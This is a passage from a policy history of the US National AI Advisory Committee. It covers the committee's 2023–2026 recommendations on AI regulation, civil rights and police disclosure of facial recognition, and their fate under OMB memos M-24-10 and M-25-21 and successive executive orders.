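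### The guide to regulation of July 2023

Within three months of the joint statement, Pasquale had helped to produce a very different text, NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI*, a non-decisional document published in July 2023. It came from a nine-member working group on regulation and executive action, which included Pasquale, Haven, Ballantyne, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Victoria Espinel of the software trade association and the law professor Daniel Ho chaired the group. *Rationales* cites *The Scored Society* twice and *The Black Box Society* once, for the points that secrecy makes bias harder to detect and that some critics want more transparency. Two researchers from outside the committee assisted, and the document does not record who wrote which part.

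The group listed nine kinds of harm that people attribute to AI, from inaccurate results and bias to a threat to human existence, and ten things a government might do about them. It mainly argued that the remedy has to fit the harm. For example, a tax on energy-intensive computing might reduce pollution, but it would also make computing more expensive for researchers who want to test AI systems for errors.

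Licensing was one of the ten options, and would let only qualified parties do certain things, such as train a model above a certain size. The group noted that licensing can benefit consumers by raising standards. But it can also protect established companies from competition, and it might reduce the number of people able to build or examine advanced models.

The group pointed to New York City, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Such rules need an agreed audit standard and perhaps an official body to accredit the auditors. General-purpose models make this harder because the same language model might decide who gets a job or merely help people find vacancies. The group therefore thought audits and impact assessments might work better for particular uses of AI. This is a useful addition to the April statement, which had asked for audits without saying what the auditors should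 examine.

The guide is far more cautious than the statement. In April Pasquale and his co-signers had written of overwhelming evidence of harm, but the July group declined to judge which of the nine concerns were valid or most urgent. This does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind, since the guide was meant to explain the options and the group's members would have found it hard to agree on a ranking.

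### The committee's recommendation on civil rights

In their September 2023 paper, Haven and colleagues pointed out that the AI Risk Management Framework leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept. The full committee addressed this the next month, recommending that federal agencies using the Framework in areas that affect civil rights set their risk tolerance so that AI does not violate those rights. If an agency found even the best available technology too risky, it could choose not to use AI at all.

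In its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024), the committee called the four members' paper a "precursor" to this recommendation, which is the clearest case of the committee adopting something the four had argued for. The recommendation also contains the most visible trace of Pasquale in any formal recommendation. Where the committee advises agencies to use the best available algorithms and data sets, the first footnote cites his 2019 article *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*. He may have written the passage, but any of his colleagues could have added the citation.

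Under the same recommendation, each agency should also explain, with examples, what algorithmic discrimination looks like in its own field. The housing department, for instance, might describe how a tenant-screening program could disadvantage Black applicants without using data on race. Agencies that enforce civil rights law should have enough technical skill to investigate such programs, and NAIAC suggested that they consider special offices staffed by computer scientists, ethicists, social researchers and lawyers. Permanent offices would have been an advance on the Year 1 report, which had relied on fellowships and temporary transfers to bring technologists into civil rights agencies.

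Still, the recommendation covers much less than the April statement. It is mostly about discrimination and does not mention privacy legislation, public audits or a right to an explanation. It offers very little to innocent people whom software wrongly flags for benefit fraud if the mistakes are spread evenly across racial and other protected groups. NAIAC mentioned "other automated system harms" but did not define them. It also repeated the September paper's link between civil rights and citizenship.

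### More meetings, and few visible disagreements

The four had wanted much more public deliberation. NAIAC held 14 public meetings between June 2023 and early May 2024, including its subcommittee's. In June 2023 it heard from the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the National Fair Housing Alliance and the American Association of People with Disabilities, among others, and devoted a separate session largely to labor unions. Most of these speakers represented people AI systems might harm, which is close to what the four had asked for.

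NIST's *NAIAC Public Comments* records no written comments for the two September 2023 meetings and one for the October meeting.

The four had also said that the public deserved to see where members disagreed, and the committee did less to meet this request. The Year-Two report has no section of member perspectives like the one that included their statement. In its recommendations, NAIAC typically states that a quorum approved them but doesn't report the arguments or the votes. To learn how the members differed, people had to search the meeting recordings, or the minutes where the committee had published them.

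The request for new worker protections made little progress in the committee's second year. In the fall of 2023 NAIAC recommended a program to help adults learn new skills and a campaign to help older workers, veterans and caregivers find careers in technology. Neither would limit how employers use algorithms to manage workers. By the spring of 2024 Ballantyne was co-chairing the workforce group, which planned to go beyond a "narrow reliance on reskilling".

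In November 2023 the committee published findings on how AI affects marginalized groups, including disabled, Black and Indigenous Americans. In October 2024 it published two sets of proceedings, one on civil society and human rights and one on "just transitions" for workers. All three are non-decisional documents. The four members had wanted the committee to investigate AI that seems human, but no title on NIST's list of NAIAC publications is about that subject.

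### Facial recognition missing from the FBI's list

The Law Enforcement Subcommittee began work in August 2023, about four months after the four members had asked for it to convene "immediately". Ballantyne was one of its ten members. The others included an assistant chief of the Miami police, an ACLU lawyer, and executives from the data company Palantir and from Rank One Computing, which sells facial recognition software. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the subcommittee.

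One of its first proposals concerned the AI use case inventory. For 2022 the Justice Department had published a single page with one entry, an FBI system for sorting crime tips. According to NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), the page omitted facial recognition, although the FBI had used it in criminal investigations for almost a decade and the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals Service and the federal firearms agency also used it. The department added a few entries in 2023, but none on facial recognition or license plate readers.

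Yet government auditors found that the department had complied with every inventory requirement. Official guidance let agencies leave out "sensitive" law enforcement uses, and the department could decide without outside review which uses were sensitive.

The subcommittee wanted a strong presumption in favor of public disclosure. An agency could withhold details that would seriously undermine an ongoing investigation or put someone in danger, but it would have to disclose that a tool exists and roughly when officers may use it. It would have to document each decision to withhold, get its Chief AI Officer's approval, and submit to oversight. The subcommittee also answered the objection that disclosure would teach criminals how to avoid the police. It said that knowing a tool exists would hardly ever spoil an investigation, and that the FBI had itself described its facial recognition system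 in a 2019 privacy assessment.

In May 2024, NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* recommended yearly reports on any law enforcement tool that affects people's rights or safety, because a list of tools does not tell the public how often the police use them or for what. For facial recognition, an agency would count its searches by type of crime, source of the image and job of the person searching. It would also report the yearly cost, including any part that private donors paid. If an agency said it used facial recognition to find violent criminals, but its report showed that 700 of its 1,000 searches were for shoplifting, residents could object to the policy without learning anything about an individual case.

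The committee made two other proposals about steps to take before officers rely on a tool. In February 2024 it recommended that agencies write a policy for each high-risk tool and publish the policy if the tool belongs in the inventory. That September it voted unanimously for a checklist for testing AI in the field, according to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*. The four members had asked only that the subcommittee meet and that the committee stop neglecting criminal justice, and by then both had happened.

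### What the Biden administration adopted

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Its opening principles include civil rights, and it lists the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights among the steps to build on. It also says that employers should not use AI in ways that "undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue worker surveillance" or cause other listed harms. This was a statement of policy that workers could not enforce in court.

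In its Year-Two report, NAIAC listed nine matches between the order and its own earlier proposals. The last pairs the four members' statement with the order's principles on civil rights and workers. The committee called these "corresponding" actions, which doesn't show that its proposals influenced the order. Civil rights groups and unions had been asking for similar things, and the White House had written the Blueprint a year earlier. In a one-page summary of its impact published around the same time, NAIAC took credit for the first eight matches and left out the ninth.

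Even some of the eight are doubtful. The order launched a pilot of a national computing resource for researchers, which NAIAC had supported, but it cited the task force that had designed the resource rather than NAIAC. The match is closer on Chief AI Officers, since NAIAC had asked for a senior AI official in each agency and the order required agencies to appoint one with much the same duties.

The detailed safeguards came on 28 March 2024 in OMB's memorandum M-24-10. Like the 2023 draft, the memo set minimum practices for uses of AI that agencies had to presume affected people's rights or safety. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted software to help decide disability claims. Before using it, the department had to:

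1. assess the software's likely benefits and risks, including the risk of discrimination;
2. test it under realistic conditions;
3. have an office that had not built the software evaluate it;
4. consult the groups it would affect.

Once the software was in use, the department had to keep monitoring it. It had to tell a veteran when the software contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer a human review and a way to opt out. An agency that did not follow the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or its Chief AI Officer granted a waiver.

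The memo covered much of what the four members had asked for under the heading of audits and impact assessments, including redress and some participation. But it applied only to federal agencies, so a private landlord or hospital could ignore it. The evaluators also worked for the agency, whereas the four had wanted audits in the public interest. NAIAC noted that the memo did not require agencies to publish figures on how they used their tools.

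The State Department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* came closer to combining rights with the Framework. It shows how an organization could use the Framework's steps to protect international human rights, which do not depend on citizenship. The profile resembles what the four members argued for in September 2023, but it is voluntary, and there is no sign that they inspired it.

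The request to Congress failed. When Biden left office in January 2025, the United States still had no comprehensive federal privacy law.

### What changed in 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He also revoked the 2023 order on racial equity that contained the government's definition of algorithmic discrimination. In October 2023, NAIAC had recommended that agencies build on that definition, so its recommendation now relied partly on a revoked order. The four members had wanted Congress to pass a statute, which would have remained in force after the change of President.

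In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to apply the minimum practices. Agencies still had to test such systems, assess their impact (including on civil rights and privacy), monitor them, and give people a chance to appeal. OMB dropped the separate duties to look for and reduce discrimination, to notify people of adverse decisions, and to offer a way to opt out. The veteran in the earlier example could still appeal, but might never learn that software had played a part. In 2014, Citron and Pasquale had described much the same problem with the scores that companies give people.

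Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers and their inventories. The inventories had a firmer basis than Biden's order, since they came from an order Trump had signed in 2020 and a later act of Congress. The FBI listed 50 uses of AI for 2025, up from 19 the year before, and the Justice Department as a whole listed 315, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. The department had listed only one use for 2022. The subcommittee wanted this kind of disclosure, but the figures do not show that its advice was the cause. The FBI was probably using more AI, and the department had merged some widely used tools into single entries, so the totals are hard to compare.

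### NAIAC since January 2025

The committee met on 28 January 2025, eight days after the inauguration, and approved a draft report for President Trump. MeriTalk listed the report's ten subjects, which include the workforce, education, health, governance and law enforcement. The first of the report's five overall priorities is American competitiveness and innovation. Civil rights are on neither list, although the committee may have discussed them under governance or law enforcement. The report's proposals included a national campaign to teach the public about AI, a scheme for testing AI models, and full staffing for the National AI Initiative Office, which the committee had already requested in 2023.

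There is little sign of activity after that. The terms of the remaining original members, including the other three signers, ended in April 2025, and those of the Law Enforcement Subcommittee's members ended in March 2026. Unless the Commerce Department has since renewed or replaced them, the only members left are the four who joined in September 2024, whose terms run until September 2027. As of July 2025, no meetings were scheduled, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page.

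NAIAC still exists in law. The Commerce Department's *Federal Advisory Committees* page still listed it in September 2026, without the "Terminated" label that appears beside some other committees. The Fulcrum reported that members of a General Services Administration committee studying responsible government use of AI learned by email in February 2025 that the government was ending their committee. Congress requires NAIAC to exist, so the administration cannot lawfully abolish it that way, but it can leave seats empty and schedule no meetings.

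By the fall of 2026 the White House had set up a separate AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted its charter by mid-October. NAIAC is also required by statute to advise the President on such questions.
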